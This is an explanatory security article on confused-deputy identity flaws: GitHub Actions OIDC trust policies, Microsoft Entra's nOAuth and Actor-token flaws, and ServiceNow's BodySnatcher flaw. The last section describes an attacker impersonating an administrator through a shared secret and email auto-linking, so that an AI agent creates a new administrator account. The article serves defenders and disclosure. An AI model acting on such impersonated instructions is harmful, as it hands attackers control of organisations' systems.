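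The only barrier to the attack was AppSync's own check, which was the kind of repair Hardy had rejected, where the deputy inspects a name before using it. AWS now recommends an aws:SourceAccount or aws:SourceArn condition in any policy that grants access to one of its services. Such a condition in the victim's trust policy could have stopped the attack despite the parsing error, provided that AppSync reported the account it was really working for, not one taken from the ARN it had been given.

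## Build jobs that sign in to the cloud: GitHub Actions tokens

Software teams use GitHub to store their code in repositories, and GitHub Actions is its service for running automated jobs on that code. A job might test each change or publish the finished version of a website to AWS. A job that publishes to AWS needs access to the team's AWS account, usually through a role like the ones customers lend to vendors.

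Teams used to store a permanent cloud key in GitHub, which carried the same risk of theft as storing one with a vendor. Skverer (2026) points out in *Sub:jugation* that teams rarely replace such keys and that one leak can compromise live systems. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, cites an incident with the build tool tj-actions/changed-files in which stored secrets ended up in job logs.

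In October 2021, GitHub introduced an alternative based on OpenID Connect (GitHub, 2021). GitHub signs a short-lived token for the job, and the cloud provider exchanges it for temporary credentials, so the team no longer has to keep a cloud key in GitHub.

### From job to credential

Suppose that Marlow keeps its website's code in a repository called marlow/website. An administrator registers GitHub as an outside issuer in Marlow's AWS account and creates a role that accepts GitHub's tokens. Publishing a new version then works as follows:

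1. A developer adds a change to the main branch, the official line of the code. GitHub starts a job, which follows a file of instructions called a workflow. The workflow must give the job permission to request an identity token.
2. The job asks GitHub for a token with AWS as the audience, using a temporary credential that GitHub has placed on the job's machine.
3. GitHub fills in the claims, including the repository and branch, and signs the token.
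4. The job sends AWS the token and the ARN of the role it wants.
5. AWS checks the signature against GitHub's public keys and compares the claims with the role's trust policy.
6. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials, and the job uploads the website.

The token lasts less than five minutes, according to Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023). GitHub describes the cloud credential as valid for a single job, but a log entry in Datadog's article shows a job requesting one for an hour. AWS credentials expire at a set time rather than when the job ends, so a thief who copies one may be able to use it after the job has finished.

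### One issuer for every repository

GitHub normally signs tokens for all repositories under one issuer name, so anyone who creates a repository can get a token with a genuine GitHub signature. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* distinguishes this kind of shared issuer from a private one, whose name belongs to a single organisation. Unlike a private issuer's name, a shared issuer's name doesn't identify the tenant, so the receiving service has to find the tenant in another claim. Fernhill is also a shared issuer, because it signs for all its customers' agents.

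The audience doesn't distinguish one GitHub customer from another either. Jobs that use the standard AWS sign-in tool all request the audience "sts.amazonaws.com", and a job can set its own audience. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* warns that even an audience that looks random may be the same for everyone. The vendor env0, for example, gives all its customers the same 32-character string.

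Marlow's administrator could write either of these trust conditions:

| Claim | Weak condition | Sound condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | GitHub | GitHub |
| Audience | sts.amazonaws.com | sts.amazonaws.com |
| Subject | No condition | repo:marlow/website:ref:refs/heads/main |

Suppose three jobs present tokens, each with a valid GitHub signature and the right audience. The tokens' subjects are in GitHub's older format, which most existing repositories still use.

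| Subject of the token | Weak condition | Sound condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| repo:marlow/website:ref:refs/heads/main | Admits | Admits |
| repo:stranger/test:ref:refs/heads/main | Admits | Refuses |
| repo:marlow/hackathon:ref:refs/heads/main | Admits | Refuses |

The stranger's token is a genuine one issued to the stranger, and it correctly names the stranger's repository. Under the weak condition, AWS doesn't check that name, so it lets the stranger assume Marlow's role.

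GitHub runs the repositories, so it knows first-hand which one a job belongs to. The tenant is therefore a proven identity, provided that the customer's policy checks it. With the external ID, by contrast, AWS had only the vendor's claim about the tenant.

Since August 2022, organisations on GitHub Enterprise have been able to get tokens with their own issuer name instead of the shared one, as Datadog explains. The signing keys stay the same, but a role configured to accept only this issuer rejects tokens from other organisations even if its subject condition is missing.

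### Searches for open roles

In 2023, four groups of researchers looked for roles that lacked the condition, according to Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration*. The published studies used the same basic method, which was to collect role names from workflow files in public repositories and then test whether each role would accept a token from the researchers' own repository.

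Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* has the largest sample, about 1,500 AWS roles and Google Cloud service accounts. Dozens of them, probably a few per cent, accepted anyone's token. Rezonate contacted a few dozen organisations and individuals.

Datadog Security Labs tested more than 500 roles from over 275 AWS accounts and obtained credentials for "a number" of them. It reported every affected role for which it could find a contact, but did not publish how many roles were affected or how many it reported.

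In *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, Rijal, Nipper and Emek expected to find one or two open roles but found several organisations with them in the first few hours, though the study gives no totals. Some of the roles belonged to AWS, which fixed them. One was used to publish software images for AWS's code examples, and an older one had "admin" in its label.

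These searches could find only roles whose names were public, so they do not show how common the mistake was among private repositories.

Datadog's most detailed case is a role at the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS). The code for its policy checked both subject and audience, but in separate blocks with the same name. Terraform, which generated the policy from that code, kept only the last block and silently dropped the subject check. An outsider could have read and overwritten backups of government code, including private repositories.

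GDS fixed the policy within 26 hours of the report and found no exploitation in its logs. It told Datadog that an attacker could not have changed live services immediately, but that restoring a tampered backup might have changed them.

Wiz found the same duplicated block in a popular online tutorial. At the time, AWS's setup form had no field for the repository, so a customer who filled it in correctly still had to edit the policy afterwards.

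### What AWS now refuses

AWS emailed affected customers in August 2023 and added GitHub fields to the form. Wiz reports that on 6 September AWS began refusing new trust policies for GitHub that had no subject condition, but Datadog dates the restriction to June 2025. AWS now has similar rules for more than a dozen shared issuers, including GitLab and Terraform Cloud, so the later date may be when it extended the restriction beyond GitHub.

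The check runs only when somebody creates or edits a policy. According to AWS's documentation, the check does not evaluate existing policies, so an old role can remain open until its owner edits its policy.

The check is also fairly lenient. According to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, the subject condition must be present and must not consist solely of wildcards, the characters that match any text. As described, this would allow "repo:*", which matches every subject in GitHub's default format. Unit 42 lists such always-true conditions among the common mistakes. AWS's form is stricter and requires an organisation name without wildcards, but it fills in wildcards for the repository and branch if the customer leaves them blank.

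### What the subject shows about a job

A subject can do more than identify the tenant. By default it combines the repository with one fact about the job, as GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* sets out:

| Job | End of the subject, after "repo:marlow/website:" |
| --- | --- |
| Runs on the main branch | ref:refs/heads/main |
| Runs on a tagged version | ref:refs/tags/v2 |
| Tests a proposed change (a pull request) | pull_request |
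| Uses the "production" environment | environment:production |

An environment is a named destination for which a team can set rules. If a job uses one, the token's subject contains the environment instead of the branch. A role that requires "environment:production" therefore does not check the branch, and code from an unreviewed branch might reach the production website. AWS and GitHub recommend setting rules on the environment to limit which branches can use it. GitHub enforces those rules, but AWS cannot confirm from the subject that they exist.

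GitHub's tokens have separate claims for the branch, the environment, the account that started the run and the exact version of the workflow file. In February 2026, AWS (2026) began letting trust policies test selected GitHub claims besides the subject and audience. Before that, according to a test by the developer site Classmethod, a policy could not use the default subject to require both a particular branch and a particular environment. GitHub (2025) added a claim that identifies the individual job, so auditors can trace a token to the job and machine that requested it.

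A customer can also require a particular workflow. Marlow could write one approved publishing workflow, have all its repositories use it and tell AWS to accept only jobs that run it. The policy should still check the repository, because other organisations can reuse a public workflow, and the workflow's name doesn't identify whose repository started the job.

Unit 42 observes that only the build platform can authoritatively identify the temporary machine it has just created. AWS therefore has good reason to trust GitHub's statements about the repository, branch and workflow, which together come close to a task identity. These statements show where the job's instructions came from, but AWS does not check the instructions themselves. If a Marlow developer adds a line to the publishing code to delete the website, the next token will have the same subject as the last one, and only the role's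 permissions will limit what the job can do.

Some claims are true but prove little, because anyone can choose their value. A stranger can name a workflow "publish-production" in their own repository, and GitHub will sign a token that contains that name. Unit 42 gives the same warning about branch and environment names. All of these names are useful only together with a repository that the stranger does not control.

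### Loose patterns and reused names

A misplaced wildcard can let outsiders satisfy a subject condition. If Marlow's policy accepts "repo:marlow*", it also accepts tokens from an organisation called marlow-tools, which anybody could register. To test for this mistake, Rezonate had to create a GitHub organisation for each target, so it tested only 20, chosen at random, and found one vulnerable.

The pattern "repo:marlow/*" rejects other organizations' repositories but accepts any of Marlow's, so the hackathon project from the earlier test could publish the company's website. Its owners may not have secured it carefully, since it was never meant to have access to anything important.

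Even a cloud role that requires an exact subject can end up trusting a different owner. When an organisation changes or deletes its GitHub name, the name becomes available again after a waiting period. A new owner can then recreate the old repository and, under the older format, get tokens with the same subject. If the previous owner forgot to delete the cloud role, it will accept those tokens.

Skverer works for Astrix, which sells tools for managing such roles, and examined the cloud accounts it monitors. Of the GitHub owner names that AWS roles trusted, 14% were free for anyone to register. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the figure was 24%.

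An outsider also needs to know which role to request. Skverer found about 10,000 public workflows that signed in to a major cloud, and 13% of them displayed the role's identifier. Applying that share to the roughly 60 owner names that disappear each month, Skverer estimates that eight usable roles become exposed monthly. This assumes that abandoned projects display their identifiers as often as other projects do.

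Skverer reported the problem to GitHub in February 2025. GitHub's remedy, which GitHub (2026) announced in April 2026, adds permanent numbers for the owner and repository to the subject. The first version joined name and number with a hyphen. Boost Security Labs' *Sleeper Squats* explains the flaw in this: GitHub names can contain hyphens, so a stranger could register an organisation called marlow-5120 and get old-format subjects identical to Marlow's new ones. GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day and later reissued it with a character that names cannot contain:

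```
Older format:  repo:marlow/website:ref:refs/heads/main
New format:    repo:marlow@5120/website@8841:ref:refs/heads/main
```

GitHub uses the new format for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. Older repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in, and those who opt in must also update their cloud policies. The change protects many forgotten roles without any action by their owners. A stranger who recreates an abandoned repository today gets a subject containing numbers, which the role's old condition does not match. Someone who recreated it before the deadline can still have a matching subject.

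Boost Security Labs notes that PyPI, the Python package index, had avoided the problem by checking the owner's ID number in a separate claim and ignoring the subject text.

### Code from outside contributors

Public projects let strangers propose changes. A contributor edits a copy of the repository, called a fork, and submits a pull request. The project's build jobs often run the new code to test it before anyone has decided whether to accept it. If such a job can get an identity token, the contributor's code can use the token.

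Unit 42 found that CircleCI, another build platform, ran jobs for pull requests from forks in the context of the original project and gave them tokens with that project's identity. Anyone who submitted such a pull request could therefore obtain a token that the project's cloud roles might trust. In June 2023 CircleCI introduced a default setting that withholds tokens from these jobs. It told Unit 42 that its customers had identified no vulnerabilities.

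GitHub generally issues no identity tokens to pull requests from forks. Argos' *GitHub OIDC and tokenless authentication* (2026) describes how Argos, a service that receives uploads from build jobs, handles these pull requests. Argos checks with GitHub that the workflow run is in progress, then issues its own short-lived token. This check confirms that the run exists, but the code still comes from an outsider.

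Withholding tokens from forks does not help if an outsider can influence one of the project's trusted jobs. Unit 42 describes a build step with a script injection flaw, which lets an outsider's text run as a command. The job is then a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses the project's authority to carry out the outsider's instructions. Every claim in the job's token is true, so AWS has no reason to refuse it. If the flaw is in Marlow's hackathon repository and the website's role accepts "repo:marlow/*", the outsider can replace the website. If the role's condition named marlow/website instead, AWS would refuse the hackathon job's token.

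## Signed tokens with unproven users: two Microsoft Entra flaws

Companies use Microsoft Entra ID, called Azure Active Directory (Azure AD) until 2023, to manage their employees' accounts. Each company has its own tenant, where its administrators create accounts and enter details such as names and email addresses. Entra is also an outside issuer for other companies' applications. When an employee clicks "Log in with Microsoft" on one of them, Microsoft signs a token identifying the account.

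Like GitHub's build tokens, Entra's tokens mix facts the issuer knows first-hand with values someone else chose. Microsoft knows which tenant and account a user signed in to. It may not know whether the email address on the account is the user's, because an administrator can enter any address without proving control of it. Microsoft copied the address into the token anyway and signed it along with everything else.

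### Finding an account by its email address

In June 2023, Descope, a company that sells sign-in software, disclosed that some applications used this email claim to decide whose account to open. Descope named the flaw nOAuth.

Suppose that Larkspur lets travellers from any company log in with Microsoft, and that a stranger has an Entra tenant containing a user with Alice's email address. Larkspur could then receive these two tokens:

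| | Alice's token | The stranger's token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | Microsoft, for Marlow's tenant | Microsoft, for the stranger's tenant |
| Audience | Larkspur | Larkspur |
| Subject | K58 | T03 |
| Email | alice@marlow.example | alice@marlow.example |
| Account found by email | Alice's | Alice's |
| Account found by issuer and subject | Alice's | None |

Microsoft signed both tokens for Larkspur, and neither has expired. The issuer check doesn't exclude the stranger either, because Larkspur's customers use many different tenants and Larkspur accepts tokens from all of them. If Larkspur looks up accounts by email, it opens Alice's account for the stranger. Larkspur is then a confused deputy, since it uses its access to every traveller's bookings for someone who supplied only a name. Larkspur did at least receive a signed token containing better evidence than the email address, whereas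 ServiceNow's AI agent platform accepted an email address with no token about the user.

The email claim matches the stranger's directory entry. Larkspur's mistake is to treat the claim as proof that the user controls the address. Microsoft never checked that, so the address is still only an asserted identity.

Companies invite guests from other organisations into their Entra tenants, and a guest's address usually belongs to a domain that the host doesn't own. Woodruff (2025), of the identity security company Semperis, explains that Entra therefore doesn't require an email address to match one of the tenant's verified domains. A tenant verifies a domain by adding a record to the domain's public settings, which only someone who controls the domain can do.

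Descope tested hundreds of websites and applications and found "quite a few" that were vulnerable, though it gives no count. They included a design application with millions of monthly users. Two companies that handle sign-in for other businesses were also vulnerable, because when someone who had registered with an emailed link later clicked "Log in with Microsoft", they merged the two accounts if the email addresses matched. A victim of this version of the attack didn't need a Microsoft account. Both companies fixed the problem within four days of hearing from Descope.

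### Why the key is issuer plus subject

The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, the standard behind this kind of login, forbids applications from using email as a unique identifier. They can rely only on the combination of issuer and subject to identify a user. An issuer must give each user a subject that no other user has, and must never reassign it. Neither requirement applies to email addresses, phone numbers or names.

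Email addresses make poor keys even when nobody is attacking. *The False Identifier Anti-pattern* (Dingle, 2023) gives the example of a company that assigns Fred Smith the address fsmith@company.com, then gives the same address to a new hire, Frida Smith, after Fred leaves. An application that uses the address as its key will show Fred's data to Frida. Addresses can also change for a whole workforce when one company takes over another, and employees still need to reach their accounts.

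Dingle, Microsoft's director of identity standards, also describes an accountant with one email address and four accounts at three companies. An accounting application that identifies her only by that address can't determine which company she is working for. If one of the accounts exists for a confidential investigation, its data may get mixed in with her ordinary work.

The subject avoids these problems if the application stores it together with the issuer. In Entra, the issuer's name contains the tenant's ID, and Entra generates the subject for each user of each application. Woodruff notes that Entra does not let anyone modify the subject. The stranger can therefore copy Alice's email address but cannot obtain a token with Marlow's tenant ID and Alice's subject.

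The issuer and subject identify a returning account, but not its owner. Larkspur still needs a way to connect Alice's first Microsoft login with the trips Marlow has already booked for her. It could email a link to the address in its own records and connect the two only after Alice opens it. Descope recommends this step before merging any accounts, and Woodruff found it was common among applications that resisted the attack. Once Larkspur has stored Alice's issuer and subject, it needs her email address only for sending mail.

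### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's documentation already advised against using email as an identifier when Descope reported the problem on 11 April 2023. Microsoft strengthened the advice within about a week and changed the tokens in June. Microsoft's *Migrate away from using email claims for user identification or authorization* explains that new applications serving several tenants no longer receive addresses from unverified domains unless their developers ask for them. Microsoft also added an optional claim, xms_edov, which indicates whether the email domain's owner has been verified.

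An address counts as verified if, for example, it belongs to a domain that the user's own tenant has verified, or if the user signed in with a one-time code sent to it. The stranger's copy of Alice's address is not verified, but the address that Fred and Frida Smith used is, so even a verified address is a poor key. Microsoft's sample code uses the new claim only while an application is moving its accounts to a new key. If an account is still filed under an email address, the code checks that the address is verified and then refiles the account under the tenant's ID and the user's permanent object ID, which serve the same purpose as issuer and subject.

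The new default has two exceptions, which Microsoft's manual still listed in 2026. Single-tenant applications continue to receive unverified addresses, which carries less risk because users from other tenants can't log in. The second exception covers multi-tenant applications that had already received unverified addresses. Removing the claim could have locked out some of their users, but keeping it preserved one of the conditions for the attack. Microsoft's *Potential Risk of Privilege Escalation in Azure AD Applications* (2023) reports that the company notified these applications' owners and gave them guidance.

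By 2025, the status of xms_edov was unclear. Woodruff found that Entra's settings page no longer offered the option. Developers could still add the claim another way and receive it in tokens, but Entra then warned them that it was not a valid optional claim.

### Nine of 104 applications

In late 2024, Semperis began testing how many applications were still vulnerable. Its researchers examined all 1,017 OpenID Connect integrations in the Entra App Gallery, Microsoft's catalogue of outside applications, and found 104 that let anyone sign up. In each, they created an account from one tenant and tried to access that account from another. They owned both tenants, so the tests affected no real customers.

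The attack worked on nine of the 104 applications, or about 9%. One was a human resources system, which normally holds personal data about a company's entire staff. Others had access to users' mail and calendars in Microsoft 365, so an intruder might have been able to reach those through the application.

The sample contained only products with a free tier or a trial, so it was not random. Woodruff nevertheless suggests extrapolating from it to the "tens of thousands" of available applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft nOAuth Flaw Still Exposes SaaS Apps Two Years After Discovery* (2025) gives the resulting estimate as at least 15,000 vulnerable applications. At a rate of nine in 104, that would imply more than 170,000 applications in total, which seems inconsistent with Woodruff's "tens of thousands". The test is better evidence that the flaw was still present in Microsoft's own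 catalogue well over a year after the public warning.

Marlow could do little about a vulnerable supplier. The stranger logs in through a different tenant, so Marlow's rules, such as requiring a second login factor, don't apply, and Marlow's Entra logs don't record the login. To detect it, Marlow would have to obtain the supplier's logs and look for logins with no matching entry in Marlow's logs. Woodruff concludes that a customer can only press the supplier for a fix or stop using the product. A supplier's assurance that it has fixed the flaw may be wrong, because Semperis found vendors who believed they had fixed it when the attack still worked.

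Semperis and Microsoft disagreed about how much Microsoft should do. Microsoft closed Semperis's case in April 2025. In June it repeated that developers should follow its guidance and added that those who didn't could be removed from the gallery. Under the OpenID standard, the error is the developers', as Microsoft maintained. But Woodruff argues that leaving the fix to developers exposes customers to a mistake they can't see, and asked Microsoft to warn customers about applications that accept unverified email addresses. Woodruff acknowledges that some warnings would be false alarms, because many of those applications use the address only to send mail. Still, customers would learn something they can't find out for themselves. Microsoft was also the only party that could protect users of every affected application at once, by removing unverified addresses from the tokens it signed.

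### A signed service and an unsigned user

The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered the second flaw, CVE-2025-55241, in July 2025. Unlike the unverified email address in the first flaw, the user's identity was not covered by a signature.

Microsoft's services often make requests to one another for a user. If an administrator creates a group through Exchange, the email service, Exchange may have to add the group to the company's directory. For such requests it used an Actor token, an undocumented credential issued by an older Microsoft sign-in service. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, describes the arrangement, which worked as follows:

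1. Exchange obtained a signed Actor token. The token named Exchange, the tenant and the service that Exchange wanted to call, and stated that Exchange could act for other people.
2. Exchange placed the Actor token inside a second token, which named the user. This outer token had no signature.
3. The receiving service checked the signature on the Actor token and carried out the request as the user named in the outer token.

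One receiving service was the Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for reading and changing a tenant's accounts, groups and settings. It handled the information in the two tokens as follows:

| Information | Where it appeared | How Azure AD Graph treated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service making the request | Signed Actor token | Proven: Microsoft had issued the token in Exchange's name |
| Permission to act for others | Signed Actor token | Proven |
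| Tenant where Microsoft issued the Actor token | Signed Actor token | Proven, but not compared with the tenant in the outer token |
| Tenant to act in | Unsigned outer token | Asserted, and accepted |
| User's internal number, or netId | Unsigned outer token | Asserted, and accepted |
| User's email address and login name | Unsigned outer token | Ignored |

By design, an Actor token did not name a user, so anyone who held one could act as any user in the tenant. The receiving service had no proof of the user's identity and relied on Exchange to name the right person, much as AWS relies on a vendor to send the right external ID.

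A customer's administrator could obtain an Actor token in Exchange's name within their own tenant, as Mollema did in a test tenant, so the signature did not prove that Exchange was calling. The token should have given Mollema access only to that tenant, where an administrator already has broad powers. To enforce this limit, Azure AD Graph had to compare the tenant in the signed token with the tenant in the outer token.

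Azure AD Graph did not make that comparison. Mollema changed the tenant in the outer token, expecting a refusal, but received an error message that the user did not exist. The API had accepted the token and looked for the user in the other tenant. When Mollema named a user who existed there, the API returned the data.

Microsoft's current guidance for developers requires the missing check. An application should confirm that the tenant in a token matches the tenant where it stored the data, then check the subject and the program acting for that subject. Checking only the tenant is too weak because a tenant contains programs as well as people, and the application may admit all of them.

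### Access to any tenant

An attacker with an Actor token from a single tenant could have acted as any user in almost any other tenant. Mollema thinks the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some countries were probably safe from a token issued in the public cloud, because they have their own signing keys.

As an ordinary user, the attacker could have read a company's staff records, groups, security policies and stored keys for encrypted disks. As a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra, they could have created accounts, changed the policies and gained access to the company's email, documents and Azure systems.

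Each Actor token was valid for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it during that time. The tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules a company uses to restrict logins, so no customer setting could have blocked the attack.

Using Actor tokens left almost no record. Microsoft kept no log when it issued one, and a service could write the unsigned outer token without contacting Entra. Azure AD Graph didn't log individual requests either, so an intruder who only read data would have left no trace in the victim's tenant.

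Changes usually left an audit entry, in which Entra recorded the impersonated administrator's login name but Exchange's display name. Someone reading the log could easily have mistaken the change for the administrator's own work. Mollema and two other researchers used the mismatch to write a search for past misuse. The search excludes some operations where Microsoft's services legitimately produce the same combination.

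The attacker still needed the netId of a user in the target tenant. Microsoft assigned netIds in sequence, and Mollema estimated that an attacker could guess a valid one in minutes to hours. Practical 365's *Death by Token* (2025) reports that Microsoft argued for a lower severity score because finding a netId takes "measurable effort". That effort is a weak defence, because a netId identifies a user and was never meant to prove anything. The official record, MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

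### The repair and the missing logs

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, the day he found it. Microsoft asked him the next day to stop testing, and on 17 July it had a fix in place worldwide that made Azure AD Graph compare the tenants. On 6 August, Microsoft also blocked the use of customers' credentials to obtain Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph, which in effect reserved those tokens for its own internal services. Microsoft published the vulnerability on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September.

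Microsoft was already due to retire Azure AD Graph and had announced that requests to it would stop working on 1 July 2025, two weeks before the report. However, a heading in Microsoft's manual gives 31 August as the end of extended access. Practical 365 adds that in 2018 Microsoft had officially retired the service that issued Actor tokens.

Microsoft detected no abuse in its internal telemetry. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* (2025) quotes the company's notice telling customers they did not need to do anything. Practical 365 instead recommends running Mollema's search, and questions how Microsoft could know that nobody had used the flaw when the use of Actor tokens left no logs. Microsoft may have had records that its customers could not see. Its finding is more convincing for changes to data, which usually left audit entries, than for reading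 data, which customers could not detect.

### Proof of the user

Comparing the tenants stopped one customer from reaching another's data, but it did not prove who the user was. A service with an Actor token could still name anyone in the tenant where Microsoft had issued the token as the user behind a request.

Microsoft was already trying to remove this kind of access. Six days before Mollema's report, *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) described applications that could impersonate users "without providing any proof of user context". Kannan, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, reported that more than 200 engineers had dealt with over 1,000 such cases in Microsoft 365. They reviewed how the applications called one another, withdrew old sign-in protocols and rebuilt some of the systems that depended on them. Mollema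 objects that Microsoft has not disclosed how many services still use Actor tokens.

Signing the outer token would have only partly helped. If Exchange had signed it with a key that customers could not use, Azure AD Graph could have verified that Exchange had named the user, but a bug or break-in could still have caused Exchange to name the wrong one. Azure AD Graph needed evidence from the user's own login. For example, Exchange could have swapped the user's login token for one that named both the user and Exchange, and Microsoft could have signed both names. A stolen token would then have given access to one user's data rather than the whole tenant's.

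This doesn't work for a job that runs at night with nobody logged in. For such a job, Kannan restricts the application itself. If it needs to read certain SharePoint sites, Microsoft gives it permission for only those sites. SharePoint then has no user to verify and can decide on the request using only the application's proven identity.

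## An email address taken as proof: ServiceNow's AI agents

Many large companies use ServiceNow, a cloud platform, to run internal services such as IT support and staff requests. In January 2026 the security firm AppOmni disclosed that a stranger could have acted as almost anyone on the platform, including an administrator, by supplying that person's email address. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's chief of security research, found the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) and named it BodySnatcher. Unlike the applications in the nOAuth case, ServiceNow received the address without any signed statement about the user.

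### How a chat message becomes a user's request

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, handles tasks such as password resets and support tickets. It matches each message to a topic, a workflow whose possible steps a developer defined in advance. Employees can also reach the chatbot from outside applications such as Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. The Virtual Agent API, an interface for other programs, receives the messages from these applications.

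Suppose that Marlow has connected its staff chat application to ServiceNow, and Alice wants a new laptop:

1. Alice, who is logged in to the chat application, writes to the chatbot.
2. The chat application passes her message to Marlow's ServiceNow installation, together with her email address and a secret that identifies the channel.
3. ServiceNow checks the secret, finds the user with that email address and treats the message as coming from that user.

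ServiceNow calls the matching in the last step auto-linking. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes in an API guide that the platform "authenticates the provider", meaning the outside channel, and then links the user by the email address in the request. The secret is evidence of which channel is calling, but the caller only asserts that the user is Alice. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2025) nevertheless describes a user whose address matches as "authenticated".

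This arrangement can be reasonable. In the manual's sample script, the address comes from the messaging platform's own records, so Alice can't type someone else's. ServiceNow relies on the channel to identify the user correctly. Amazon documents a similar trade-off for its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore.

The arrangement requires that nobody else can pose as the channel. ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* (2025) tells each customer's administrator to create a secret. The channel can either send this secret with every message, as a static token, or use it to compute a hash of each message and send that instead. Hashing keeps the secret out of the messages and exposes any later alteration. But anyone who has the secret can compute a valid hash for a message that names Alice, so a hash is no better than a static token as proof of who the user is.

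### A shared secret and a bare email address

Now Assist AI Agents, ServiceNow's application for running AI agents on its platform, came with new channels for outside agents to communicate with ServiceNow's own. These channels used a static token and auto-linking, both of which had a weakness.

ServiceNow had shipped the channels with the same secret in every customer's installation. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer where the channels were active. The channels also required only an email address to link the sender to a user's account.

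The effect of each weakness depends on the other:

| | Marlow has its own secret | All customers have the same secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Users must log in to link their accounts** | A stranger can neither pose as the channel nor link to Alice's account | A stranger can reach the chatbot, but only as an unknown outsider |
| **An email address is enough** | Marlow's channel can name any user, and so can anyone who steals its secret | A stranger who knows the secret can act as any user whose address they know |

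AppOmni confirms that the shared secret alone gave its holder no special privileges, because Virtual Agent still treated the sender as unauthenticated. Linking accounts by email would not have helped a stranger who couldn't get a message accepted. With both weaknesses present, the secret no longer proved that a message came from the channel, and the email address in the message was the only evidence of who the user was.

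According to The Stack, Costello's explanation is that ServiceNow expanded an old chatbot and reused a credential that had previously given access to something fairly limited. Hardy's compiler also became dangerous only when it gained authority.

### What the AI agents added

AppOmni considered the combined risk of the two weaknesses "relatively minimal" without AI agents. An attacker might have sent a company's support staff a message that appeared to come from an administrator, for instance asking them to create an account. But the staff's replies would have gone to a preset address that the attacker didn't control, which limited the attack.

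AI agents could do much more than the chatbot's fixed topics, and the Virtual Agent API could reach an internal ServiceNow topic that started them. Costello found that an agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user behind the request had the right permissions. According to AppOmni, the general belief had been that a customer had to deploy the agent to a channel with the AI features switched on. ServiceNow's official interface for outside agents required an account, but it fed requests into the same queue as the Virtual Agent API, which didn't require one.

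One of the example agents that ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table. ServiceNow also stores users and their roles in tables, so that agent running with an administrator's rights could create another administrator. Costello demonstrated this, starting with no account and only an administrator's email address. It was a confused-deputy attack much like the one on BILL.

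The agent asked for confirmation before creating the account and again before assigning the role. But it asked in the conversation, where ServiceNow had identified the attacker as the administrator. The attacker couldn't see the questions but could still answer yes. Confirmation would have protected the real administrator only if the questions had reached them by another route, such as a notification in their own ServiceNow account.

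Multi-factor authentication (a password plus something like a code from a phone) and single sign-on (logging in through the company's central system) didn't stop the attack because they apply when someone logs in. The attacker didn't need to log in as the administrator, since auto-linking had already attached the conversation to the administrator's account. Costello also concluded that mandatory single sign-on would not have been enough to keep the attacker out of the newly created account. An agent with administrator rights could change the login rules, and an attacker could do serious damage without opening the ordinary interface.

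### The fix and the evidence on misuse

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. AppOmni lists these versions:

| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now Assist AI Agents, before 5.2 | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17 | 5.1.18 |
| Now Assist AI Agents, 5.2 series | 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API, before 4.0 | Up to 3.15.1 | 3.15.2 |
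| Virtual Agent API, 4.0 series | 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's entry in the official register, published by MITRE (2026) on 12 January, lists the affected versions of the agent application as starting slightly later, at 5.0.26, and rates the severity 9.3 out of 10. According to the entry, ServiceNow had updated most of the installations it hosts. It gave the update to self-hosted customers, partners and hosted customers with "unique configurations", some of whom may have had to install it themselves, although AppOmni told cloud-hosted customers that they had nothing to do.

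*AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) reports that ServiceNow told customers in January that it was unaware of any exploitation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in its 14 January assessment. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-12420* shows a predicted exploitation score of just 0.001, but this forecast has little bearing on whether the flaw was exploited before the fix.

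Past misuse might have been hard to spot. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether someone impersonated the user who started the conversation. He suggested looking for an unfamiliar network address in the transaction logs, or for a new account with an email address from outside the company. An intruder who created no account would have left only the first of these clues. ServiceNow may have had better records than its customers, so its statement is some evidence, but a customer probably couldn't confirm it from conversation logs alone.

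### Was the agent or the login at fault?

AppOmni called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found until then. ServiceNow described it in milder terms, saying that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another and "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". The two accounts are compatible, because an attacker impersonating an administrator could create other administrators. AppOmni describes the worst case, and it sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents.

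Others saw an ordinary security bug. Willing points out that the attack needed no clever prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads. In *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations*, a post for the security firm Snyk, Thoemmes blames broken authentication, poor identity checks and agents with too many privileges.

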